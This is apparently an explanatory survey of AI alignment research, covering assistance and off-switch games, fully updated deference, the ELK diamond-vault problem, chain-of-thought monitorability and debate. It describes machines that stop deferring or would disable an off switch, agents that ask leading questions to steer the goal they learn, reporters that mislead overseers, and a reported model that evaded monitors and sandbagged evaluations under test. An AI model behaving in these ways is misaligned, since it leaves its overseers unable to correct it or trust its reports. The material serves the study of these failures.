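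Barnett cited a 2017 talk by MIRI researcher Nate Soares as evidence of what MIRI used to believe. Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI to fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron.

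Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict human judgements. He said the complexity of human wishes mattered because it made the right goal harder to get into a machine's preferences, and that putting knowledge into its predictions was a different and much easier task. Barnett answered that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

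The older writings give some support to both readings. The Outcome Pump doesn't predict or understand anything, and in a note added to the essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky says the story isn't about an AI but about how much information human values contain, and so how much a builder must get a superintelligence to want. But *Value is complex and fragile* (2012) gave readers some reason to think the worry was about understanding, because it used the same story to describe advanced AI and said that a mind unlike ours "wouldn't know what not to do".

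### Why the timing matters

Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected language skills like GPT-4's so early, before AI could match people at science in general. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that had been right, people would have had almost no time to use a machine's grasp of language to make its successors safe.

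This weakens one part of Bensinger's 2013 argument. He pointed out that programmers must write a machine's goal before it becomes superintelligent, so they can't ask a superintelligence how to write it. They can now ask a system that understands their language without being superintelligent. A developer who wants a tidying agent to follow the manager's intentions no longer needs to use free space as a crude substitute for them. She can have a language model read each instruction, look at what the agent did, and judge whether the manager would be satisfied.

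MIRI's researchers doubted that this helped much. One reply compared it to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. Such a call also gives a machine's builders easy access to human judgement, but it doesn't make the machine act on the answer. Bensinger asked for concrete ways that good language understanding would make superintelligence safer. In response, another participant suggested making systems reason in text that people can read.

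Soares thought that GPT-4's judgements were also in the wrong form for a very powerful optimizer. He argued that it is easy to know to call an ambulance for a woman in labour, but much harder to identify a goal that remains good when a machine pursues it as far as possible. Suppose that one in every 10,000 plans is harmful but gets top marks from a language model. A developer who tests the model on a few plans will probably never see the error. An optimizer that searches a million equally varied plans will find about 100 of these harmful ones on average, and their top marks mean it will not reject them. Barnett accepted that extreme optimization could expose bugs in a human-level judge, but he still considered having such a judge to be progress.

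When Barnett asked what future models would be unable to do, Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1991, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it suggests something like extrapolated volition. He didn't expect the next generation of models to pass. The test would show whether a model can work out why a direct list of values is inadequate, but not whether it would pursue those values.

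### What current models leave open

We now know from language models that a machine doesn't have to be superintelligent to understand most everyday intentions. Language models still misunderstand some of them, but an agent that deletes the accounts today is probably able to understand that an office needs them.

It is harder to say whether models "want" to do what people mean, partly because "want" is unclear here. One participant in the debate with Barnett asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Training to predict text doesn't settle the matter, because several different internal processes could produce good predictions. Another participant thought current models do care about people's preferences, but doubted that they care robustly. On this view, a model should also have no competing aims, apply its values correctly in new situations,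 and keep doing so under much heavier optimization.

The experiments in which models noticed that a request was ambiguous or had no stated task, then acted anyway, support Bensinger's point that knowledge doesn't always determine choices. They don't show that the models were pursuing some other goal, because a habit of continuing with the obvious next step would produce the same behaviour. Training can make models more likely to ask about a problem they notice, as CLEAT did in simulated conversations, which is evidence against any claim that models will inevitably fail to act on what they understand.

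Good behaviour in tests is hard to interpret for the same reason as the free-space agent's good behaviour while the manager was watching. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, asked Barnett what an agent would end up aiming for if it were trained on the verdicts of a language model acting as judge. It might aim for outcomes that the judge rates as good, outcomes that the judge would rate as good if nobody had interfered with it, or outcomes that are actually good for people. An agent with any of these aims would behave the same way as long as the judge was accurate and the agent couldn't tamper with it.

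David Krueger also argued that the same small difference between a system's values and a person's might be harmless in a chatbot but dangerous in a robot, which has many more ways to act on it. An agent that has answered questions well for a year has shown that it understands them. If the manager then gives it control of the drive, the backups and the log she uses to check its work, it can do things it never had the chance to do before.

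## Machines designed to be uncertain about what people want

One way to keep an agent's aims from diverging from the manager's is to have it pursue only what she wants. The agent starts out unsure what that is, so it has a reason to ask her and to take her corrections seriously.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the mathematical model for this, which researchers now call an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine. A parameter θ describes what the person wants. She knows θ, while the machine has only a probability for each value θ might take. At every step both players see the situation s, each chooses an action, and both receive the same reward:

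reward = R(s, person's action, machine's action; θ)

In this model, the machine's reward depends on what the person wants, not on whether she approves of the result, so an agent gains nothing by tricking the manager into praising a badly tidied drive. The machine also doesn't take on the person's desires as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it makes her coffee but doesn't want any itself.

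### Why both players teach and learn

Neither player earns anything extra for teaching or learning, but both have a reason to do so. In an example from the paper, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose she slightly prefers paperclips, valuing each paperclip at 0.51 and each staple at 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. But a robot that saw this might infer a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth 0.02 less, but a robot that infers balanced tastes from this will make 50 of each, worth 50. Her choice works only if the robot interprets it correctly. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains, what a robot learns from an action depends on the person's whole strategy, including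 what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

The robot can ask questions for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot that asks what the button with the steam symbol is for. In an assistance game, asking a question is an action like any other, so the robot can use the value of information to decide whether to ask, as REVOIR does.

The game also affects when the robot asks. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) describes a robot that has to bake a pie for someone who is busy. It doesn't know which filling she wants, but every pie needs dough, so it makes the dough first and asks about the filling when she is free. In another example, a robot fetching an apple doesn't know whether she would want a wormy one put in the trash or the compost. It asks only if it finds worms. A system that had to learn her whole goal before starting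 work would ask about worms every time.

### The off-switch game

An assistance game can also give a machine a reason to let someone stop it, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues show in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot considering an action can take it at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or tell her what it plans to do and wait. Waiting amounts to asking for confirmation, since she can let the robot go ahead or switch it off.

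Suppose the action is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. She knows which, and the robot doesn't.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch itself off | Nothing happens | 0 |
| Wait for a person who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time | 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−20) | 4.6 |

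Waiting is best because the person stops the action when it would do harm and allows it otherwise. If lightning stopped the robot half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad. This is the same as the result that free, reliable information never lowers expected utility. Even a robot that is 99% sure its action is good should wait for a perfect judge, because waiting is then worth 9.9 and acting 9.7. The result requires the person to recognise a harmful action from the robot's description, which may be too hard if the plan is complicated.

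### When the person makes mistakes

A judge who errs 10% of the time changes the answer at high confidence. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, the values are:

- Acting: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−20) = 9.7
- Waiting: 0.99 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 0.1 × (−20) = 8.89

She now does more harm by blocking good actions than she prevents by blocking bad ones. With these payoffs, the robot should stop waiting for her decision once it puts the probability that the action is good above 18 ÷ 19, or about 0.947. Sometimes that is the right design, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

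The switching point depends on the stakes. If a bad action were worth −1,000 instead of −20, a robot that was 99% sure would value acting at −0.1 and waiting at 7.91. So a robot may stop asking about routine matters but still ask about possible disasters, provided it recognises them.

The robot's incentive to ask also depends on the kind of mistakes people make. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that they err mostly when little is at stake. In Anthropic's experiment, however, about 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Suppose a person approves every good action and 86% of the bad ones. In the original game, waiting for her would be worth 6 − 0.4 × 0.86 × 20 = −0.88. A robot that knew this would switch itself off rather than ask her. Approval fatigue therefore weakens both the protection that asking provides and the robot's incentive to ask.

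Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × (sensitivity of her choice to the value) − |μ| × (chance that she overrides the robot)

The incentive is how much better waiting is than the best alternative. "Sensitivity" is how much more likely she is, on average, to allow an action as its value to her rises. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks and the first term approaches zero. If she still sometimes overrides the robot by mistake, the second term doesn't disappear, so with enough learning the incentive becomes negative. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds something similar when the person first signals her preferences. If she isn't perfectly rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it remains uncertain.

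A designer could exaggerate the robot's uncertainty to keep it waiting, but this would make the robot less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a very unsure robot can't tell which one to propose.

### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* uses this point to object to the whole approach. Suppose people ask a machine to let them shut it down because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. The machine may do better to observe them until it has learned what they know, and then pursue the goal itself. Once it has "fully updated" on the evidence they can provide, it no longer has a reason to defer to them.

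An agent can stop asking after only two approvals. Suppose the office manager's agent wants to archive a certain kind of folder, with the payoffs above. It is initially 60% sure that she would want this, and assumes that each of her answers has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. If she approves, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.54 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.931. That is below 0.947, so the agent asks again next time. If she approves again, the probability reaches about 0.992, and the agent stops asking.

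Usually the manager would be glad the agent had stopped asking, because a third request would be unnecessary. But suppose both prompts said "old client folders", which she took to mean folders for former clients, when the agent meant any client folder more than five years old. Her second approval repeated the first mistake and added no information, so the agent should still be about 93% sure and still be asking. Because it has stopped, she will discover the mistake only if she notices a missing folder.

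The game treats acting without asking and disabling the off switch as the same choice. In practice, an agent that has stopped asking about folders might still leave its off switch alone. But its goal gives it no reason to preserve the switch if it expects her to do more harm than good with it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their game makes the person's decision the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch first, learn what it needed, and then decide whether to act.

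### When disobedience helps

The person's mistakes can also be a reason to want a machine that doesn't always obey. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and can follow it or do something else. The robot infers what the person wants from all the orders so far. The paper cites DWIM as a forerunner.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if a person sometimes gives bad orders, an ideal robot that tries to infer what the person wants does better than one that always obeys. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

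The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of what the person might care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave robots models with too few or too many features, meaning characteristics of an action that could matter to the person. Robots with too few features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

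Suppose the manager's agent considers only a file's age and size. When she tells it to keep one large report from 2015 and delete the rest, it can't explain the exception and may treat it as a mistake. An agent that also considers who opens each file can see that the auditors use the report, so it has a reason to obey.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain them. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were.

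*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a mistake that this check would miss, in which a robot's software treats two different actions as one. For example, an office agent might record both "move to trash" and "erase permanently" as "delete". It watches the manager move files to the trash and predicts every "delete" correctly, so it passes the check. When it starts working by itself, it erases files permanently.

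### A sign error that no answer can correct

Carey's main example is a machine that chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The person's wishes are represented by θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one machine out of ten, the formula that connects those wishes to rewards has a bug because a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus.

| Action | Value if θ = 0 | Value if θ = 1 |
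|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty machine calculates it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. More information makes this worse, because the surer the machine is that θ is 1, the higher it rates the risky action. In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50, which lowers her average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, she loses on average whatever orders she gives.

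An off switch doesn't help if the machine can decide whether to obey it. The proofs in *The Off-Switch Game* don't apply, because they assume that the machine's beliefs about the person's goal are correct. If the machine has to shut down when told, the person can order the safe action and press the switch if the machine ignores her. Her payoff is then 1 with a sound machine and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average if there is a 90% chance that the machine is sound. But this fails if the faulty machine can reach the risky outcome without the switch ever becoming available.

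Carey tried two ways of changing the machine's rewards to prevent this. A large reward for shutting down made even a sound machine shut itself down without being told to, so it produced nothing of value. Giving the machine exactly the reward it would have received by continuing worked if avoiding the switch slightly reduced its reward, but failed if avoiding the switch brought a small benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's hardware. He recommends a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even if the rest of the program is wrong. The machine would also need some incentive to keep the module. He thinks an assistance game could probably include one.

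A machine can also be wrong about how people's wishes lead to their choices. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines methods that infer goals from behaviour. A method that assumes people choose well but with some randomness can still identify the best behaviour if, in every situation, the person's most likely choice is the best one. The testers who approved dangerous commands did not meet even this fairly mild condition, because their most common choice was wrong. A machine that learned from their approvals could conclude that people want dangerous commands. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that the real link between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of the usual models, and work out how far a model can differ from this link before the error passes a given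 limit.

### How a machine could gain by influencing the answers

A machine that takes its goal from people's answers may have a reason to influence those answers. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes agents that select their own future values. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) analyses the problem for agents that pursue a goal while still learning it, so that the person's feedback becomes something for the agent to optimize.

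Suppose an agent adopts whatever goal the manager states. It will score 10 if she says "delete everything", which is easy, and 4 if she says "sort it all by client", which is harder. A neutral question gets each answer half the time, so the agent averages 7. If it asks "Shall I just delete everything, as most offices do?", it gets the easy answer 90% of the time and averages 9.4. The agent therefore does better by asking the leading question, and its scoring includes no penalty for influencing her answer.

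The paper distinguishes three kinds of learning process:

- **Riggable.** The agent can push the goal it learns in a direction that suits it, as the leading question does.
- **Unriggable but influenceable.** The agent can't change the average of the goals it might end up with, but it can still affect which one it gets. For instance, it could hurry the manager until her reply was no better than a coin toss. The odds would still be even, but the answer would no longer reflect what she wants.
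- **Uninfluenceable.** The goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control, and the agent treats answers as evidence about those facts.

In the uninfluenceable case, the agent asks the neutral question because it is more useful than the leading one. If the manager would answer "delete everything" to the leading question nine times out of ten regardless of what she wanted, the agent would learn nothing about her wishes from that answer.

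Assistance games meet this condition in theory, because θ is fixed before the agent acts. The agent still needs an accurate model of how its wording affects people's answers, or it will treat a prompted "yes" as sincere. And people don't always have an existing preference for the agent to discover, as when the manager picked a cut-off year only because the agent asked for one.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* offers a "counterfactual" method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent pursues the goal it would have learned if it had behaved in some standard way, such as asking a neutral question, so it gains nothing by manipulating the manager's real answer. But the agent has to estimate what she would have said, and that estimate can be wrong.

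### Replies to the objections

Some defenders of assistance games accept that the machine will eventually stop deferring and don't consider this a flaw. They argue that once it has learned what people want, human corrections can't improve its choices. They also think it's unreasonable to expect a machine to learn well from evidence and still stay open to persuasion forever. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the machine has learned the wrong thing. A machine with Carey's sign error would also stop deferring, and would be as confident as one without the error.

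*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) uses the example of a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't sure what that colour is. The machine could ask people good questions about colour, but no answer would stop it making paperclips, because its uncertainty doesn't extend to whether people want paperclips at all.

The usual remedy is a broader prior. A prior is the set of probabilities a machine starts with, and a broad one covers many possible goals, including ones its designers think unlikely. The simulations by Milli and colleagues support this, since extra features did much less harm than missing ones. Carey replies that the prior would have to cover everything that could matter, and that no computer can reason exactly about every possible world and set of values, so engineers would have to use shortcuts that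 could contain mistakes. A broad prior would also not have fixed his sign error, which was in the formula that uses θ rather than in the range of values θ could take.

Another reply is that the machine may never become certain. Several goals can fit everything a person has said or done, and no amount of such evidence would show which is right. The manager may keep the 2015 report because the auditors need it or because it was her first, and her past behaviour would look the same either way. But a machine that stays uncertain has reason to ask her only if she can help resolve the uncertainty. In the formula for the incentive to wait, the variance is multiplied by how sensitive her choice is to the action's value.

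People's wishes also change, but the original model keeps θ fixed. Suppose the manager's agent assumes a 2% chance each month that she changes her mind about archiving those folders. Its confidence then falls from 0.992 to about 0.935 in three months, and it asks her again. Asking again would catch the misunderstanding about "old client folders" only if the new question were clearer.

### AssistanceZero: an assistant that learns the goal by watching

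Early studies of assistance games used tiny problems with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger problem in a version of the video game Minecraft. An assistant tries to help a person build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the blocks and lose a point for each wrong one.

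Assistants trained with PPO, a standard method, did almost nothing. The researchers think this is because an untrained assistant places most blocks incorrectly, so it first learns that building loses points. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to simulate possible moves and choose the best.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, and the other also imitated an expert human helper. A program trained on recordings of five people played the builder.

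| Assistant | House completed (%) | Builder's actions | Built by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8 | 240 | 2.3 |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4 | 241 | 2.9 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6 | 179 | 26.0 |

The AssistanceZero assistant also reduced the number of actions real people needed to build a house. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert.

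The assistant also learned from corrections without any special instructions. In one case it built the walls too high, the person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the rest. Like the robot that makes the dough first, it could start on work that required little knowledge of the goal, such as digging out the foundation once the person had outlined it.

The assistant could only move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing. It couldn't ask questions, so the experiment supports the claims about inference and correction but doesn't test how well such a machine asks for clarification. The people also had a complete blueprint, which an office manager seldom has.

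To help PPO learn, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed, instead of having it share a reward with the person. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a language model this way. The assistant would talk with a model playing a user with a hidden task, and another model would then judge whether the assistant had completed it. They expect that such an assistant would learn to ask clarifying questions, since the task would often be too complex to explain in a message or two. CollabLLM and CLEAT already reward models for how simulated conversations turn out. In all these schemes, though, the reward depends on a judge's verdict rather than on the person's real goal, so an assistant could still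 gain by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies a person and an assistant who work together repeatedly. The person can see something about the world that the assistant can't, and the assistant sees only her actions. The paper gives the first learning methods proven to be efficient in this setting, and measures success by how far the pair falls short of the best joint strategy in hindsight. The model assumes that both players actually share one reward, so the proof would not cover a machine with Carey's sign error.

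## Asking about plans that people cannot inspect

A machine in an assistance game asks questions because it is unsure what people want, so once it becomes sure, rightly or wrongly, it has no reason to keep asking. Designers could instead require the machine to check with people however confident it is. In 2024 Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, proposed this for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and reason about as broadly as a person. He calls the approach "do what I mean and check" in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*.

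Herd uses a good employee as a model. When she is asked to prepare some reports for the first time, she repeats back which reports she will prepare, where she will get the figures and when she will finish. When she is told to set up a European division, she brings her boss several possible plans before committing any money, because each plan would rule out different options. Even if she is certain that he needs a holiday, she asks before clearing his calendar.

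In a comment on the earlier post *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI*, Herd says the system should check with the person when the consequences it predicts pass a threshold she has set, or when it has conflicting interpretations of what she meant. It could learn her likely intentions over time, but Herd would relax this rule very little for plans with serious consequences.

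The office manager can check a plan to delete some old reports by looking at a list of files. Suppose she instead asks a far more capable agent to move all the company's records to cheaper storage. Its plan has 40,000 steps, which include negotiating with suppliers, rewriting software and changing who can open which files. She can't read all of it, so she relies on what the agent shows her. Checking protects her only if the agent picks out the choices that matter, describes them accurately, and asks someone who can judge them.

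Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists "querying the AGI user" as a problem in its own right, with difficulties that include deciding which questions have priority and not manipulating the user. It also points out that asking can resolve an ambiguity only if the system has recognised it. Herd also became more cautious. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, from 2025, he writes that having an AGI predict the results of major requests would not be foolproof, and would help only as far as the AGI could predict well. If the agent doesn't foresee that the new storage will lock out the auditors, it can't warn the manager.

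### Finding ten important choices among 40,000 steps

Suppose that ten choices in the plan matter to the manager, such as which country will hold the payroll files and when the agent will erase the old copies. The agent flags each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that it flags all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it flags each choice with probability 0.99, the chance rises to about 90%, but with 100 such choices it would be only about 37%.

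A choice that the agent fails to flag does harm only if it is also a bad one. Suppose one in ten of the agent's choices goes against what the user wants. If it flags 90% of its choices, about 10% of its ten-choice plans will contain a bad choice she never saw. If it flags 99%, about 1% will. She could probably accept either rate if the choices concern folder names, but not if one of them is whether to erase the only copy of the accounts.

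Misses also tend to come in groups. An agent that has no concept of a legal hold will overlook every choice that involves one. At the same average miss rate, grouping leaves more plans with a complete list of questions, but the incomplete lists omit several related choices at once.

If the agent flagged more steps to be safe and wrongly included only 0.5% of the harmless ones, the manager would get about 200 needless questions along with the ten she needs. As she got used to the questions, she would become worse at answering all of them.

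### Why a better search can make checking less safe

These figures apply to a plan that the agent picked without regard to what it would flag. But an optimizer compares many plans and proposes the one that scores best, which can weaken the check even if the agent hides nothing.

Suppose the agent ranks plans by how much money they save. Some of the cheapest plans do harm, because safeguards are expensive. The agent shows the manager its top plan, together with any harm it has noticed. If it reports a harm, she rejects the plan and the agent shows her the next one. She approves the first plan with no reported harm, which is either the best safe plan or a harmful plan whose harm the agent missed.

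| Harmful plans that save more than the best safe plan | Chance she approves a harmful plan if the agent notices 90% of harms | Chance if it notices 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

A thorough search might find 100 harmful plans that beat the safe ones, where a weak search might find only one. The manager and the agent remove every harmful plan they recognise, so the plan that remains is likely to contain a harm that neither of them thought to ask about.

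The table's figures depend on the agent overlooking each harm independently and learning nothing from a rejection. If all 100 harmful plans send payroll files to the same careless supplier, the agent could rule out the rest after her first rejection. She could also limit the agent to three proposals, which would lower the chance that she approves a harmful plan to 27%, but the other 73% of the time she would have no plan.

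In a discussion below Arbital's page, Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how serious this is for systems that act on predictions of what people would approve. Yudkowsky expects a powerful search to find some extreme plan that people would approve by mistake and that would kill them. Christiano thinks ordinary errors in predicting people would mostly cause small failures, because a system doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that its user won't order her death. He accepts that something may go wrong if the system optimizes its plans to avoid objections, but says that such optimization should never happen.

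Nobody designed the manager's agent to get around her objections, but resubmitting the next-best plan after each rejection has some of the same effect. Christiano's reply is more convincing for a system that treats a rejection as evidence about what she wants and restarts its search.

### The diamond in the vault

Even if the agent raises the right question, the manager still needs an accurate answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine whether people can train a system to answer accurately when they can't check the answer themselves.

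In one example, a building called the SmartVault uses sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. An AI system runs the machinery. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system searches for a sequence whose predicted video people would like. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge only the predicted video.

A sequence that keeps the diamond safe produces a good video, but so does one that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict the second video correctly, the predictor must somehow account for the picture. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, a part of the model that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answers "no", people can reject the plan without understanding how the trick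 works.

The obvious way to train the reporter is to use easy cases. People watch a weak AI run the vault, where they can tell what happened, and they reward the reporter for giving the right answers. The hope is that it will go on answering correctly when the plans become too complicated for people. But there are two quite different methods by which it could succeed in training:

- **Direct translator.** The reporter converts the predictor's information about the diamond into terms people use. If the predictor tracks what is at every position in space, for instance, the reporter looks up where the diamond is.
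- **Human simulator.** The reporter works out what a person would conclude after seeing the actions and the video, and gives that answer.

The two methods agree whenever people can tell what happened. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up from the organisation that published the 2021 report, shows where they part:

| What the camera shows | What has happened | Human simulator | Direct translator |
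|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on the pedestal | The diamond is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Diamond on the pedestal | The diamond has gone | "Yes" | "No" |

People can't recognise cases like the second row, so they can't include them in the training data with the right label. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If people mislabel ten of 1,000 training cases, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and a perfect direct translator matches 990, so training would favour the simulator.

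A human simulator can give a false answer without any wish to deceive. The manager might ask her agent whether all the records survived the move. If she usually judges this by a dashboard that counts files, a human simulator will answer yes when the count is right, even if half the files are blank.

More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues favour independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough system could find plans that fool them all. Alignment Research Center also discusses training reporters by rewarding varied answers, since a direct translator's answers vary more because they distinguish between situations that look the same to people. But a reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers at random.

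The argument leaves open whether real systems will learn to be human simulators. Christiano and colleagues think direct translation may well be the most natural thing for a model to learn, because the predictor has already done most of the computation it requires. But they want methods that succeed even in the worst case, so they reject any method that has one plausible way to fail. Their example also assumes that both the person and the predictor reason with a tidy network of probabilities, which no real model does. They reply that a method that works on messy models ought to work on this simple one too.

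Herd wants people to begin while an AGI is still fairly weak, asking it how it would interpret various commands, correcting it, and repeating this as it becomes more capable. That should expose many ordinary misunderstandings. But people can check the answers only in cases they understand, and in those cases an accurate reporter and a human simulator give the same answers.

### Reading the machine's reasoning

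People can sometimes check a system's account against its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many current models write before they answer or act. If the storage agent's chain of thought included "the dashboard won't show that the files are blank", the manager or an automatic monitor could catch the problem.

This kind of check has become less reliable for at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability"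 has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they measure what Astra can do rather than what it does for an ordinary user. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the flagging relied partly on the chain of thought, a less revealing chain would also lower the count. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

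Developers may go further in this direction to gain efficiency. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of their work without producing text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people couldn't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who took part in the debate about GPT-4 and human values, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

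### Can people judge work they could not do?

Someone who receives an accurate description must still be able to evaluate it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some in which researchers had planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. If five of every 100 claims were wrong, reviewers like these would catch about two of the errors and object to nine or ten correct claims.

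The experts also didn't always act on the errors they noticed, even though they were working in their own field. They changed 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, and 17% where it was right. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about deploying AI agents in companies, warns that compulsory human oversight can give false assurance if the reviewers can't do the checking.

Debate is one way to help a person judge something she doesn't understand well. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and she decides between them. She may be unable to find the flaw in a plan herself but able to recognise it when an opponent points it out. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer.

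Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgments from non-experts on ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, then read a debate or questioned an adviser, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19.

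| Subject | Type of help | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | One adviser | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| Science and technology | One adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Science and technology | Debate, with a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8 | 65.3 |

Debate helped in both studies, but a lone adviser didn't. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, the adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. The storage agent is also a lone adviser when it explains its own plan. The comparison is harsh, since the researchers made the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time and a real agent would probably be right more often. But the manager needs protection when the agent is wrong.

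The gains from debate are real but modest. In the science experiment, judges choosing between two statements were right only 57.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The five experiments with people averaged about 100 judgments each, and 100 random guesses would score 58% or better about 7% of the time. Carro and colleagues also tested whether people who had read a debate did better on a related question. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that carries over, but their statistical test found no evidence against chance.

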